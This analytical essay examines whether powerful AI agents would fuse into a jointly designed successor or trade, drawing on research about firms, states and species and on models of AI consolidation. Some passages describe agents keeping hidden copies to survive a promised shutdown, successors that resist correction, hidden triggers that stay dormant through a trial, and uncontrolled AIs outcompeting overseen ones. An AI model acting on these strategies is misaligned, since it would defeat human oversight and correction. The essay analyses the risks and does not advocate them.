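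Suppose one network gives a probability of 0.60 to making only paperclips, 0.01 to making only staples and 0.39 to making half of each, and the other reverses the first two numbers. Taking an equally weighted geometric average of the probabilities, and rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives making half of each a probability of 72%. An ordinary average would leave it at 39%. The geometric method favors compromises that neither network rules out, and it needs no access to their internal workings. But a network may give an outcome a high probability because it was common in the training data, rather than because the network would work to bring it about. The method therefore combines the networks' goals only where their habits already serve those goals.

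*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* uses Nash's rule to merge specialized parts of a neural network. This is evidence that the arithmetic can work on neural networks, but not that rivals could trust it, because the parts belong to one system and deception between them isn't a concern.

### Handing over the assets

Once the successor is ready, neither agent wants to hand over its assets first. Suppose the successor in the factory example has equal weights, and Clip gives it a factory, which it uses to make 100 staples. If Staple keeps its own factory, it can make another 40 staples, for a total of 140 instead of the 100 it would get by handing the factory over. Clip would get no paperclips.

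Dai proposed a way to make the handover safe. Clip and Staple program the successor to act exactly as Clip would if Staple fails to transfer its assets, and as Staple would if Clip fails. It carries out the compromise only if both transfer everything. If Clip goes first and Staple holds back, the successor makes 40 paperclips at Clip's factory, just as Clip would have done, so Clip loses nothing by going first. Staple makes 40 staples on its own, which is 60 fewer staples than if it transferred its assets. Staple therefore hands over too.

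The rule can reward sabotage when a transfer is incomplete. Suppose each side has ten factories. B has handed over all ten and A has handed over nine when an explosion destroys A's tenth. If the successor now treats A as having failed and acts as B would, it will use all nineteen remaining factories for B's goal. B would therefore have had a strong reason to cause the explosion. It would be safer for the successor to run each side's assets for that side's original goal until both transfers are complete, and for the two sides to agree beforehand on rules for accidental losses.

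To act exactly as A would, the successor must also know everything A knows and wants, so it needs something close to a full copy of A, including A's plans for a war against B. The builders have to keep B from reading that copy until the transfers are complete. The guarantee also can't compensate for lost time. If A's weapons are useless for a week while they change hands, B can attack during that week.

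Hidden assets are a more lasting problem, since the successor can't tell that a transfer is incomplete if it doesn't know what B owns. The list of assets from the first step helps, because B was trying to look strong when it made the list. If B left off a factory to keep the factory later, it also understated its fallback and probably got a smaller weight.

### Retiring the originals

Dai's procedure ends with both original agents shutting down, because an original that kept running would still have its old goal. It would prefer a successor that served only that goal, and it would know the successor's design well enough to look for weaknesses.

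If agents A and B promise to shut down at the same moment, either can easily break the promise, because it may have left a copy of itself on a distant machine. The most likely sign of a copy is unexplained use of electricity or computing power. The danger is greatest in the first days, before the successor has full control of the assets it received, because a copy with no assets is much weaker than the successor. The builders could make the successor give less weight to A's goals if it catches a copy of A working against it. That would give A less reason to leave a copy, but it would also give B a reason to plant a fake copy of A.

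An agent may keep a hidden copy of itself as insurance against a bad successor rather than as part of a plan to cheat. The two agents can arrange this insurance openly by sealing a copy of each original in storage that opens only if both sides' conditions are met. The successor could then consult the copies about what a badly worded part of its goal was supposed to mean. But a copy of Clip would be tempted to claim that Clip had always meant something more generous to paperclips. The builders can forbid the copies from changing the weights, but they can't easily stop a copy from exaggerating what its goal requires.

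### When to wait

Once the original agents retire, neither can withdraw from the fusion. Suppose Staple described its goal as making as many staples as possible, and the successor makes trillions of staples too small to hold paper together. If Staple were buying staples under a contract, it could refuse the next delivery. After the fusion, it has no assets left to withhold, and the successor is doing what both sides agreed to. The successor would also resist correction, because a corrected version would make fewer of the tiny staples.

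Because a mistake is permanent, it can be better to delay a fusion even when fusing now is better than trading. In the earlier example, each side gets 90 a year by fusing and 85 by trading, so fusing is better only if the probability *q* of a ruinous mistake in the successor's goal is below about 5.6%. If the arrangement will last ten years, fusing now gives each side 900(1 − *q*) on average.

Now let them trade for one more year while they test the successor, and suppose the tests would reveal a serious mistake half the time. If they find one, they keep trading. If they don't, they fuse. Each side then gets an average of

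85 + 810(1 − *q*) + ½*q* × 765.

Waiting a year is better than fusing immediately if *q* is above about 1.1%. At *q* = 3%, fusing now is worth 873, waiting a year is worth about 882, and never fusing is worth 850. Two agents should therefore often delay a fusion even when it is better than permanent trade, because each side loses only 5 by waiting, compared with hundreds from an undetected mistake.

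But the tests have to be able to find the mistake. The two agents could let the successor run one factory for a year, or have it recommend decisions while the originals stay in control, and compare its choices with their own. This would expose the tiny staples quickly. It would be less likely to expose a mistake that matters only when the successor controls everything, and a successor with a hidden trigger would behave well until the trial ended. If the tests can't catch the mistakes the agents are worried about, the agents gain nothing from a trial, and if *q* is also above 5.6%, they should keep trading.

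During a trial, either side can threaten to leave unless it gets a larger weight. The two can reduce this risk by fixing the weights and the end date beforehand, and agreeing that the trial must end in either fusion on those terms or a return to trade. They would need some way to bind themselves not to renegotiate.

Agents that have to guard against each other also lose more by waiting. If guards reduced what each side got from trade to 78 a year, a year's trial would be worthwhile only if *q* were above about 2.7%. An agent whose strength is declining can lose even more. In the two-pie example, B could expect 1.26 pies from fighting today but only 0.18 from fighting tomorrow. If B agrees to a trial that lasts until tomorrow, and the terms aren't already binding, A will have little reason to give it much more than 0.18 of what remains.

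## What firms, states and organisms have done

No two agents have yet fused in the way Dai described, so there is no record of how often it works. But firms choose between acquiring a supplier and buying from it, states choose between uniting and staying allies, and evolution has turned a few pairs of species into single organisms. Economists have collected the most data on firms. States most resemble powerful agents, because no court can make them keep a promise. The most complete mergers have happened between organisms.

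### When firms make rather than buy

In the United States, transactions within firms are worth roughly as much as those in markets, according to Lafontaine and Slade's *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007). The paper surveys studies that tested what makes a firm bring a supplier or retailer in-house.

| What the studies measured | What firms did when there was more of it |
|---|---|
| Equipment worth much less to anyone else | Integrated more in every study, though not always significantly |
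| Skills worth much less to anyone else | Integrated more, with one exception |
| Inputs that are hard to replace at short notice | Integrated more |
| Complexity of the input | Integrated more, with one exception |
| Uncertainty in either side's market | Integrated more wherever the effect was significant |
| Importance of having the two sites close together | Mostly unclear |
| Importance of a retailer's own effort | Integrated less |

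The first five rows strongly support Williamson's account of when trade goes badly, but the measurements are weaker than the agreement between them suggests. Many come from asking managers how specialized or complex a part is, and a manager whose firm already makes the part may be inclined to call it special. The theory claims that specialized equipment matters only when the contract has gaps. Few studies tested this, though the two that Lafontaine and Slade cite supported it. Lafontaine and Slade concede that many of the studies have statistical problems, but think the agreement across so many industries outweighs most of them.

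Economists have tested Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership much less than Williamson's. When a supplier's own investments become more valuable, Williamson's theory predicts a merger, because the two sides have more to fight over. Grossman and Hart's predicts separate firms, because a supplier that owns its assets has more reason to invest. Studies of manufacturers and their suppliers mostly favor Williamson, but one study of British manufacturing found less integration where suppliers did more research. Studies of retailing fit Grossman and Hart better. Restaurant chains, for example, tend to franchise outlets whose success depends on the local manager's effort and to run outlets directly when success depends on the brand.

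Firms stay separate partly to preserve incentives that a fused agent doesn't need, so fusion is probably the better choice more often than their behavior suggests. Most of these firms could turn to courts but still merged when their investments tied them to one partner.

### Coal contracts

Many firms in this position sign longer-term contracts instead of merging. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. When the two sides had invested more in equipment or sites suited to each other, they fixed the terms of trade for longer and relied less on repeated bargaining.

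That is a correlation, and the same managers chose both the investments and the contracts. *Regulation and Contract Design* (Kacker, 2016) uses a better test. The Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990 changed how utilities bought coal, and Kacker compared how contracts changed among utilities that the law affected differently. Where investments became less specific to one partner, utilities signed shorter contracts with fixed prices.

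Experience with a partner also shortens contracts. Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, studied coal sales from mines in and around Wyoming to utilities. Investments tied to the partner lengthened the contracts, as in Joskow's study, but partners with a history of trading together signed shorter ones, as one would expect if the prospect of future business partly replaces a written promise.

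Coal buyers rarely do without contracts. Spot markets handle only about 15% of sales, according to *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*, although the average contract shortened from around 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s. The contracts are complicated and still have gaps, but they have supported power stations that depend on a single mine, a situation close to the textbook case for a merger. An agent considering fusion should therefore first ask how much it could achieve with a much longer contract.

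### On-board computers in trucks

In the trucking industry, when one side became better able to see what the other was doing, firms fused more and traded less. This gives some reason to doubt that AI systems would trade more and fuse less if they became able to check each other's conduct.

A trucking company can hire a driver who owns a truck, or it can own the truck and employ the driver. Drivers who own their trucks take care of them. An employee may prefer to drive too fast, which wears out the engine, and then take a long break. Companies used to know little more than whether the truck had arrived on time. But the owner of a truck decides where it goes. When a dispatcher finds a load for the return trip, a driver who owns the truck can refuse it or spend time looking for other loads to bargain for more. Dispatchers usually arrange return trips at the last moment, when the truck may be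 hundreds of miles from home and the company has nobody else nearby.

Baker and Hubbard's *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004) used census surveys of 19,308 American trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. On-board computers were almost unknown in 1987 but common on long routes by 1992.

| Type of truck | Owned by the driver in 1987 | Owned by the driver in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| All trucks | 14.6% | 10.1% |
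| Usually 50 to 200 miles from base | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Usually more than 200 miles from base | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| Trailers that usually return empty (such as logging trailers) | 18.1% | 12.4% |
| Other trailers | 14.0% | 9.7% |

The pattern in each year fits the theory. Drivers owned more of the trucks on long routes, where they had more chance to speed and make up the time. They also owned more of the trucks that usually came home empty and so had no return load to argue about.

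The simplest computers cost about $500 and recorded a truck's speed, acceleration and fuel use. By 1992, companies had put computers on almost 35% of the trucks their employees drove on routes of 500 miles or more. Baker and Hubbard sorted the trucks into narrow groups, such as refrigerated food trucks based in California and used for long routes, and found that driver ownership fell most in the groups where computers spread most. If the share of a group's trucks with computers rose from zero to 20%, the share owned by drivers typically fell by 8%, and by 15% on long routes. They estimate that computers caused between a quarter and a half of the total decline in driver ownership.

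The higher figure comes from an attempt to rule out other causes. Some cargoes, such as petroleum, give a company reason to install a computer regardless of who owns the truck, because insurers and customers want the records. Baker and Hubbard used the type of cargo to predict where computers would spread, and driver ownership fell more where they predicted more computers. Their results are less reliable for short routes. A simpler statistical model that includes every group finds only a small effect, which could be due to chance. However, drivers owned no trucks in nearly half of those groups in either year, so ownership there couldn't have fallen.

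Fuel records suggest that trip recorders changed how people drove. On long routes, trucks with recorders went 0.29 miles further per gallon than trucks without them if an employee was driving, and 0.13 miles further if the owner was. Better maintenance should have helped both kinds of truck about equally, so the extra 0.16 probably came from employees driving more carefully. It was worth about $620 a year for a truck that covered 100,000 miles. Few owners who drove their own trucks used recorders, though, so the 0.16 figure is uncertain.

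Monitoring made trucking firms larger because it revealed how employees drove, and careless driving had been the main drawback of employing drivers. It did not reduce arguments over return loads. Suppose careless driving costs 10 per trip if the company owns the truck, and haggling over return loads costs 7 if the driver owns it. The driver should then own the truck. If a recorder reduces the loss from careless driving to 2, the company should buy it. If some other device instead settles the return loads and reduces the cost of haggling to 1, the driver should keep it.

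The same computers could also shift ownership the other way. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, a companion study covering 1987 to 1997, Baker and Hubbard (2003) examined whether businesses with goods to move used their own trucks or hired a trucking company. Features that monitored drivers led businesses to use their own trucks, while features that helped dispatchers find the best use for each truck led them to hire trucking companies.

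Better verification can favor either fusion or trade, depending on what agents can check. Fusion becomes more attractive if two AIs learn to verify the goals of a mind they build together but can't tell whether an existing partner is keeping its word, while trade becomes more attractive if they learn to verify deliveries and collateral. This partly answers the objection that agents able to check a successor could check each other's promises instead.

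### Has information technology made firms larger?

Across the economy, whether firms do better to merge or to contract has changed over time. In 1994 Erik Brynjolfsson, Thomas Malone and colleagues found that firms in American industries that invested in information technology became smaller on average, with the largest decline two or three years after the investment. They thought computers had made it easier to coordinate with outside suppliers.

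More recent studies tend to find growth, especially among firms that were already large. James Bessen reported in 2020 that industries in which firms built more of their own software had become more concentrated. In a 2024 study, Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues used employees' résumés to measure how much American firms invested in AI. Firms that invested more grew faster in sales and employment, and the growth was concentrated among the larger ones.

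Neither recent study cleanly tests whether technology favors mergers over contracts. Babina and colleagues traced most of the growth to new products, and a firm that sells more products may still buy its parts from outsiders. A large firm can also spread the cost of software over more customers. The results count against the simple prediction that cheaper communication will replace firms with markets, but they offer little evidence about how two separate firms should deal with each other.

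### States that gave up their independence

Sovereign states have seldom merged, even though nobody above them can enforce their treaties and each may fear that the other will grow stronger and demand better terms. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and now has 193, and only four pairs of members have merged in that time. These two problems are therefore not enough on their own to make agents fuse.

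| Members that merged | Year | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Syria | 1958 | Syria left in 1961 |
| Tanganyika and Zanzibar | 1964 | Still united, as Tanzania |
| North and South Yemen | 1990 | Civil wars in 1994 and from 2014 |
| East and West Germany | 1990 | Still united |

Most of the new members were former colonies or parts of states that had broken up, so the rise in membership doesn't measure how often mergers failed. But hundreds of pairs of neighboring states could have merged and didn't. Older unions have a mixed record. The United States and Switzerland survived. Gran Colombia, which covered much of northern South America, lasted from 1819 to about 1831. Norway and Sweden shared a king from 1814 until Norway left in 1905.

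In *Uniting States* (2011), the political scientist Joseph Parent argues that states unite as a last resort to balance against a dangerous power. He thinks leaders can make a lasting union only when the threat is particularly serious and events have forced the states to face it together. The American and Swiss unions show that states don't always value independence above everything else. Trade and communication aren't enough to bring states together either, since both are stronger than ever but unions aren't becoming more common. Parent notes that the number of states keeps rising, and that even the European Union seems to have reached a limit.

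A threat can make fusion better than both independence and an alliance. Suppose independence is worth 60 to each of two states in peacetime, and union is worth 45, because each dislikes sharing power. They stay apart. Now a strong enemy appears, and a state that fights alone can expect only 20. An alliance is worth 50 if both states honor it, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that its ally will stay out of the war. The alliance is then worth

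0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38,

so both prefer the union at 45. The threat of losing future business doesn't keep an ally honest here, because a state that has been conquered can't punish anyone. If each state thought its ally 90% reliable, the alliance would be worth 47 and they would stay separate even with the enemy at the border.

Katja Weber makes a similar argument in *Hierarchy Amidst Anarchy*, which applies Williamson's ideas to military alliances. She argues that a serious threat makes states look for help, but they bind themselves tightly only if looser cooperation would also have high transaction costs. The political scientist David Lake places alliances and empires on one scale, according to how much control one state has over another. As a state gains more control, it has less to fear from the other's opportunism but spends more on governing it.

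Chad Rector's *Federations* is the closest match to the theory of hold-up. Rector asks why states would federate when a customs union or an alliance could bring the same benefits and leave them independent, and answers that cooperation may leave one partner more exposed than the other. A small state that rebuilds its industry to serve a larger neighbor can't easily undo the change, and the neighbor could then threaten to close the border. The small state therefore refuses a customs union but accepts a federal constitution, which makes it harder for the neighbor to leave or change the terms. The larger state agrees to be bound because it would otherwise get no cooperation. Rector uses this to explain why the Australian colonies federated, and why Prussia and Buenos Aires built much of Germany and Argentina through federal bargains instead of conquest.

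Foreign threats don't explain every case. Many Syrian officers sought union with Egypt in 1958 partly because they feared that communists would take power at home. *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union* (Schwartz 2019) offers this kind of explanation as an alternative to Parent's. It is also hard to say which unions were voluntary. The Swiss cantons adopted their federal constitution in 1848, a year after the majority had defeated a league of seven cantons in a short civil war. Few unions have lasted, so a theory that fits nearly all of them could still be wrong about the next one.

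The successful unions were also partial. Before 1789, the American Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax. The Constitution let it tax, raise an army and regulate trade between the states, and left most other matters to the states. The new federal government resembled a joint successor with authority over a few domains. The states kept their own governments and militias. Eleven of them tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, which led to a war that killed more than 600,000 people.

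A union of states leaves the original groups in place, which a fusion of very powerful agents need not do. After Syria's union with Egypt in 1958, Syrians remained a distinct group, with their own officers and their own complaints about rule from Cairo. Dai's procedure would retire both original agents, so no group with the old goals would remain to break away. How often states split up is therefore better evidence about fusions in which the originals survive than about fusions in which they don't.

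### Species that became one organism

Biologists call it a major transition when organisms that used to reproduce on their own can reproduce only as part of a larger one. The best-known merger between different species produced mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release most of its usable energy. They descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Human mitochondria still have 37 genes, but the cell's nucleus now holds the genes for more than a thousand of the proteins they use.

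Mergers of separate species into one organism are very rare. The one that produced mitochondria seems to have happened only once. Chloroplasts, which let plants use sunlight, came from another merger, and biologists know of only a few comparable cases since. By contrast, exchange between separate species is common. Most land plants give sugar to fungi in their roots and get minerals in return, and this trade is more than 400 million years old.

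Separate species can sustain an exchange for so long partly because they respond to cheating. Soybeans feed bacteria that live in their roots and convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues replaced the nitrogen around some of the roots with another gas, so the bacteria there couldn't deliver any. Those bacteria reproduced only about half as well as the others, apparently because the plant had reduced their oxygen supply. The soybean has the equivalent of a self-enforcing agreement, without foresight or a written contract.

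What makes a few partners go further? In a 2015 review, Stuart West, Roberta Fisher and colleagues argued that a major transition requires the partners' evolutionary interests to be so closely aligned that little conflict remains between them. For a bacterium inside a host, this depends largely on how it reaches its next host. Suppose a mutation lets the bacterium infect 30% more strangers but reduces the number of offspring its host has by 10%. If a fraction *v* of the bacterium's descendants live in its host's own offspring, the mutation spreads when

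0.3(1 − *v*) > 0.1*v*, which means *v* < 0.75.

If 90% of its descendants depend on the host's offspring, the mutation dies out. If all of them do, no mutation that harms the host can spread by infecting strangers.

Comparisons between living species fit this reasoning. In 2017 Fisher, Lee Henry and colleagues analyzed 106 partnerships between hosts and bacteria. Losing the bacteria hurt hosts most where the bacteria supplied nutrients and passed directly from parent to offspring. Both conditions matter because the two species have to offer each other something useful and succeed or fail together.

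When two strains of bacteria share a host, the one that multiplies faster can take over even if it weakens the host. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from their mother, which reduces similar competition by keeping two parents' mitochondria from mixing. Competition also has to be limited when members of one species combine into a larger unit. In 2008 William Hughes and colleagues studied 267 species of bees, wasps and ants that live in colonies with workers. In all eight lineages they examined, the ancestral females had mated with a single male, so the first workers were raising full siblings. The workers' interests were already closely aligned before the colonies became tightly integrated.

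David Queller and Joan Strassmann have proposed defining an organism as a group whose parts cooperate a great deal and have very little conflict. They measure cooperation and conflict separately. Soybeans and their bacteria also cooperate a great deal, but the plant still needs a way to punish bacteria that deliver nothing.

Even mitochondrial genes still conflict with genes in the nucleus after more than a billion years together, because the two reach the next generation by different routes. Mitochondria pass through the mother, so a mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen can spread if it lets the plant make slightly more seeds. Many flowering plants carry such mutations, and many have evolved nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

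Species that merged did not negotiate, so their mergers can't show how two agents would agree on how to weight their goals. They also never had to hand over everything at once. Genes moved to the nucleus a few at a time, and each transfer had to work before the next. The record is also incomplete, because most failed mergers have left no trace.

### What the three records support

In firms, states and organisms alike, partners moved towards union when they depended on each other in ways that looser arrangements handled badly. For example, a factory had equipment that only one customer could use, or a state faced an enemy it couldn't resist alone. In all three, unions were more stable when the parts couldn't do well separately. Mitochondria can't live outside the cell, while Syria still had an army that could take it out of its union with Egypt.

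Even partners that would suffer badly without each other usually trade rather than fuse. Coal companies and utilities with a great deal to lose signed long contracts instead of merging, and plants have traded with fungi for hundreds of millions of years. Two agents who want to fuse should therefore be able to name a problem that a longer contract or a credible punishment would not fix.

None of these partners could verify or rewrite goals. When a firm buys its supplier or a state joins a union, the employees and citizens still want what they wanted before. Natural selection can align two species, but only over many generations and without any check on the result. The rarity of complete unions is therefore weak evidence about agents that could design and inspect a successor's goals. Such agents would avoid the differences in goals that broke up many human unions, but only if their inspections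 worked, and good inspections would also improve their contracts.

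## What the theory predicts about consolidation among AI systems

Forecasts of how AI will change the number of independent agents often conflate three predictions. AIs with different goals may fuse, copies of a single AI may displace many separate firms, or AI agents may make contracts so cheap that firms shrink.

If Clip and Staple fuse, both have consented, and the successor makes paperclips and staples. If a company run by copies of Clip undersells Staple until it goes bankrupt, nobody needs Staple's consent, and its goal gets no weight afterwards. If contracts become cheap enough, both survive and trade. Someone who saw only that the number of firms had halved couldn't tell whether they had fused or one had gone bankrupt.

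### From many AIs to one

In 2008 Dai extended the argument for fusing from two AIs to a whole society of them. If two AIs do better by fusing than by trading, their successor and a third AI may do better by fusing too, and so on until only one is left. The result would be a singleton, a world in which one agent makes all decisions at the highest level, and it could form without any AI conquering another.

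Each fusion has to save more resources than it uses, though, and later fusions may save less. Suppose ten AIs all watch each other, and each of the 45 pairs uses one unit of resources a year to do so. The first fusion leaves nine AIs and 36 pairs, which saves 9 units a year. If each fusion uses the equivalent of 3.5 units a year, the AIs stop when four are left, because the next fusion would save only 3. They would continue if larger AIs used more resources to watch each other, which seems likely for AIs that could each destroy the other.

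Dai also saw that merging might stop when two AIs are left if AIs rewrite their own goals instead of building a successor, because they may then need the trusted third party mentioned earlier. With three AIs, C can play that role for A and B, but once A and B share a goal, no third party is left to help them merge with C.

The third party, C, may cause trouble even earlier, because it has little reason to help A and B become a stronger rival and could falsely report that one of them had cheated. Merging by self-modification might therefore stop well before only two agents are left.

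### Racing to join and waiting to join

With more than two agents, the outcome also depends on who fuses first. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong and could share one pie by fusing. If only two of them fuse, they can beat the third in a war and keep 0.9 of the pie. Any three-way division gives some pair at most two thirds of the pie, so that pair would do better by fusing without the third. If war were so destructive that the winners kept only 0.6, no pair would gain by abandoning an equal three-way split, because each pair would already have two thirds.

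Breakaway pairs need not prevent a singleton, but they make its goal more lopsided. Once A and B have fused, they can expect 0.9 from fighting C, and C can expect nothing. If they bring C in instead and split the 0.1 saved by not fighting equally with it, C gets 0.05, while A and B get 0.475 each.

The race to be in the first pair also encourages carelessness. Suppose A and B can fuse today with an untested successor. If they wait, they can test it, but each then has a one in three chance of being the one left out, so waiting is worth an average of 0.33. Fusing today is better for both if the probability *q* of a ruinous mistake satisfies

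0.475(1 − *q*) > 0.333, which means *q* < 0.30.

In an earlier example, the only two agents had a reasonable alternative in trade and should have refused to fuse once *q* exceeded about 5.6%. Fear of exclusion can make agents accept a much more dangerous successor than that.

Commercial rivals may have the opposite incentive. Suppose three firms, A, B and C, compete in a market where the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. Each makes 3 units and earns 9. If A and B fuse into one seller, they cut their output and C expands. The fused firm earns 16, or 8 for each original owner, and C also earns 16. A and B each lose 1 by fusing, while C gains 7. All three would earn 36 together if they fused, but each would rather stay out while the other two fuse.

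They could sign an agreement that takes effect only if all three join. An equal split would give each 12, which is better than 9. But then everyone has a veto, and the last to sign can demand up to 18, leaving the others no better off than before. Agreement is harder to reach with more agents. If each independently has a 90% chance of accepting the terms, two agents agree 81% of the time, ten agree 35% of the time, and fifty almost never do. The group can drop the requirement that everyone join, but anyone who stays out may then gain, as C does.

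Dai's conclusion is therefore most plausible when agents that stay out of a merger are in danger, and least plausible when they can benefit from it without joining. AIs could stop merging while several large agents remain, even if combining into one successor would be better for all of them.

### AIs with overseers

The people who control AIs may also prevent mergers, because an AI that they can correct may be unable to merge with one that they can't. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai warned that if merging helps AIs compete, keeping an AI correctable could put it at a disadvantage, even if it is just as intelligent as its rivals.

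The size of this disadvantage depends on how well overseen AIs can do by trading. Suppose uncontrolled AIs fuse and get 90 each, while overseen AIs trade and get 85 each. If better contracts raise the 85 to 89, the gap shrinks from 5 to 1. Anyone who wants AIs to remain correctable therefore has a reason to improve contracts between them. The barrier to fusion also disappears for two AIs with the same overseers, so fusions might start within one company or government.

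The same post challenged a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson compared living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, where the main concern is whether the inhabitants obey the law. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property, people could live comfortably on their savings. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves. This reply is weaker if merging stops with four AIs left, or even two, since they would still need rules between them. But those rules might protect only agents strong enough to be dangerous.

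### One AI in many copies

Copies of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) can displace firms without any agreement about values. Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* notes that large firms already have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more customers. If copies of an AGI replaced a firm's staff and avoided the costs that come from differing values, these advantages would let the firm keep growing.

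One of the advantages Dai listed comes from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose a single engine maker supplies a single car maker, production is free, and the price of a car is 12 minus the number sold. The engine maker charges 6 per engine, and the car maker sells 3 cars at 9 each. The engine maker earns 18 and the car maker earns 9. If one firm owned both, it would sell 6 cars at 6 each and earn 36 instead of 27, and buyers would pay less per car.

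A contract can achieve the same result. The engine maker could charge a fixed fee of 22.5 and nothing per engine, which would leave the car maker 13.5, and both would gain 4.5. But only the car maker may know how many people want cars, and it would understate demand to get a lower fee. Copies of one AI would tell each other the true demand. So the gain from common ownership depends mainly on private information, as it does for fused agents.

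Dai took the argument to its limit and saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. Some countries might notice this, nationalize their productive resources, and put a single AGI in charge of them. Nick Bostrom had already made part of this argument in *Superintelligence*, where he observed that an AI's modules needn't have preferences of their own, so it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach. Carl Shulman had made a similar case for computer emulations of human brains, but the best emulation for each job might be of a different person with different values. Dai thought copies of an AGI could specialize and stay loyal, which assumes that learning on the job doesn't change their goals.

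### Objections to the argument from scale

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling for human-level AGI, but raised several objections in the replies to *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. In Shah's experience, people at large companies mostly agreed with the company's aims but couldn't understand its extremely large and complex plan, a problem that copies of an AGI would also have.

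Dai answered with Hanson's version of selective intervention, in which each division runs like a separate company and a chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the owner would lose the information gained from seeing which companies fail. Dai suggested giving each division separate accounts and closing any that lost money. But if a division is the only producer of something, nobody knows whether a rival would have made it for half the cost.

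Shah came to agree that conflicting interests probably hurt large companies more than poor communication does. Dai remained unsure, partly because Hanson had said that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

They also disagreed about whether rivalry between countries would force centralization. Shah pointed out that a less efficient country doesn't disappear the way a bankrupt firm does, so nothing automatically eliminates inefficient arrangements. Laws against monopolies could therefore survive, especially where voters fear concentrated power. Dai expected that countries that refused to centralize would fall behind and eventually have little say in the world's future. Both accepted that military competition would strengthen the pressure to centralize.

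Even if Dai is right about efficiency, one country won't necessarily dominate. If many countries have similar AIs, each can reorganize in the same way and none gains a lead. The argument leads to a single dominant power only if someone also has much better AI than everyone else, or reorganizes much earlier.

The argument may also not apply if the economy runs on many specialized AI services, because services that different firms build and own could have different interests. Dai saw these differing interests as a reason one general AI would outcompete the specialized services. So far, the leading models look general. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* observes that the same few companies' models are best at virtually every task, and that few specialized models exist. A firm therefore gains little by mixing different AIs, but AIs with the same strengths also have less to offer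 each other in trade.

### How a small change could produce giant firms

Economists have begun to model the limits on firm size that Dai described informally. *An Economy of AI Agents* argues that the obstacles to the growth of human firms seem intrinsic to people. People can tell each other only part of what they know, and most dislike work, whereas AIs can exchange information almost instantly and need not have any urge to shirk.

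The theory distinguishes growing within an industry from expanding into others. Within an industry, a firm's AI agents produce training data as they work, the data improves the agents, and the firm can copy each improvement to all of them. A human manager's experience also improves a firm, but the firm can't copy the manager. When a firm expands, what an AI learned in one industry may help it in another.

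The chapter summarizes a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to divide them. As AI improves, keeping many different capabilities in one firm becomes cheaper, and different markets begin to value similar capabilities. At some point the economy switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

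A simple network, much cruder than their model, helps explain why the switch could be sudden. Suppose there are 1,000 capabilities, with a link between two whenever it pays to hold both in one firm. If the links are random and each capability has 0.5 on average, the largest connected group usually contains about ten capabilities. If the average is 1.5, one group contains about 580. The change happens around an average of 1, when groups start to join faster than they run out of links. An economy could therefore change little for years while AI steadily makes more combinations worthwhile.

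### Competence and coordination

Imas and colleagues separate two abilities that an AI can have. Competence is how well it does tasks. Coordination is how well its output holds up as more agents work together. In their worked example, the output per worker of a firm with *m* workers is

*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1),

where *L* is the firm's competence and *y* is its average coordination score. The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term is the net cost of coordinating, which shrinks output per worker as the firm grows if *y* is below 1. Output per worker is highest when

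*m* = 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1.

Competence doesn't appear in this formula. If an AI becomes twice as good at every task, the firm's output doubles but its best size stays the same.

| Coordination score *y* | Best number of workers or AI copies |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (the example's human specialists) | 6 |
| 0.78 (average of all the example's humans) | 7 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

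Close to 1, a small improvement in coordination has a very large effect. Above 1, every extra copy makes the others more productive, and the example ends with one giant AI firm in any market large enough to absorb its output. In a niche market, where buyers want at most 200 units, a giant firm can't use its advantage, and firms with human specialists survive alongside AI firms.

Copies of one AI are also at a disadvantage in the model because they all lack the same skills. A coder with skills of 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of only 1.8 alone, because the weaker skill limits the whole product. A writer with the reverse skills also has 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each has a competence of 5. Adding copies of one AI never fills such a gap, so a team of people with complementary skills can outperform an AI that is better than the average person.

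AI firms can replace human ones well before they become very large. In one version of the example, all twelve human specialists keep their jobs until the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, when human-only firms disappear at once. The best AI firm at that point has only about 11 copies, according to the formula.

In the model, a firm can hire people and run copies, but it can't buy part of its work from another firm. So the model shows when large organizations become more productive than small ones, but not whether two small firms with a good contract would do as well as one large one. Imas and colleagues also describe the formula as somewhat ad hoc, so the sizes in the table matter less than the jump at 1. Even if the threshold were crossed, we still wouldn't know whether AIs with different goals can fuse.

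### Does competition preserve many kinds of AI?

Biology suggests one reason to doubt that a single AI would take over. Many species of plankton coexist even though they compete fiercely for light and nutrients in water that looks much the same everywhere. An organism that uses more energy to grow fast has less left for defense, so no species can be best at everything. Each successful species also creates opportunities for others that eat it, infect it or live on its waste.

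An AI's success can therefore limit its spread. Suppose an AI earns 10 when it is rare, but rivals learn to exploit its habits as it spreads, so it earns only 10 − 6*x* at a market share of *x*. If its rivals earn 7, it stops spreading when it has half the market. Rivals can also join forces against the strongest AI, which may be weaker than all of them together.

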